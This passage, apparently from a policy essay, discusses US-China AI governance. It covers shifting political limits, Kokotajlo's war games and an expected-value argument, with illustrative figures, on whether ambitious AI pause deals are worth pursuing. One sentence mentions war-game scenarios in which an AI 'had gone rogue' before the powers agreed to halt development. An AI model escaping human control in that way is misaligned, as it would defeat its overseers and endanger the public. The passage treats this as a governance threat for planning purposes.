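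Governments have also adopted measures they once dismissed. The Trump administration had treated AI licensing as a mistake of the Biden years, yet on 12 June, ten days after an order ruling out licensing, it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. Kokotajlo cites this as proof that political limits can change quickly. Similarly, Beijing accepted the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons after first resisting it, and the AI dialogue was revived after Trump's team had let it drop. Both of these joint measures were small, however, and Washington could restrict access to Anthropic's models on its own. The two governments have not yet adopted any joint limit on AI development that had previously been rejected.

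A crisis might change that. In Kokotajlo's war games, the American and Chinese players quite often agreed to shut down AI development, but usually after an AI had gone rogue, when it was too late to help. He also compares the present with the Second World War, when Washington and Moscow became allies after Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Rivals can cooperate closely against an obvious common enemy, but AI may not look like one until the damage is severe.

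A small chance of a large benefit can still be worth pursuing. Suppose a modest measure has an 80% chance of adoption and would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, for an expected benefit of 0.8 points. An ambitious deal with a 10% chance of adoption that would cut the risk by 30 points has an expected benefit of 3 points. Even if 48% of such deals collapsed after adoption and achieved nothing, the expected benefit would be about 1.6 points, still twice that of the modest measure.

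The comparison reverses if a failed deal does harm. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause can use up political will and lead time, and leave the world with more computing power for a faster race afterwards. If each collapse raised the risk by 20 points, the ambitious deal's expected benefit would be only about 0.6 points. All the figures except the 48% are invented, but they illustrate why a pause that is likely to break down could be worse than no pause.
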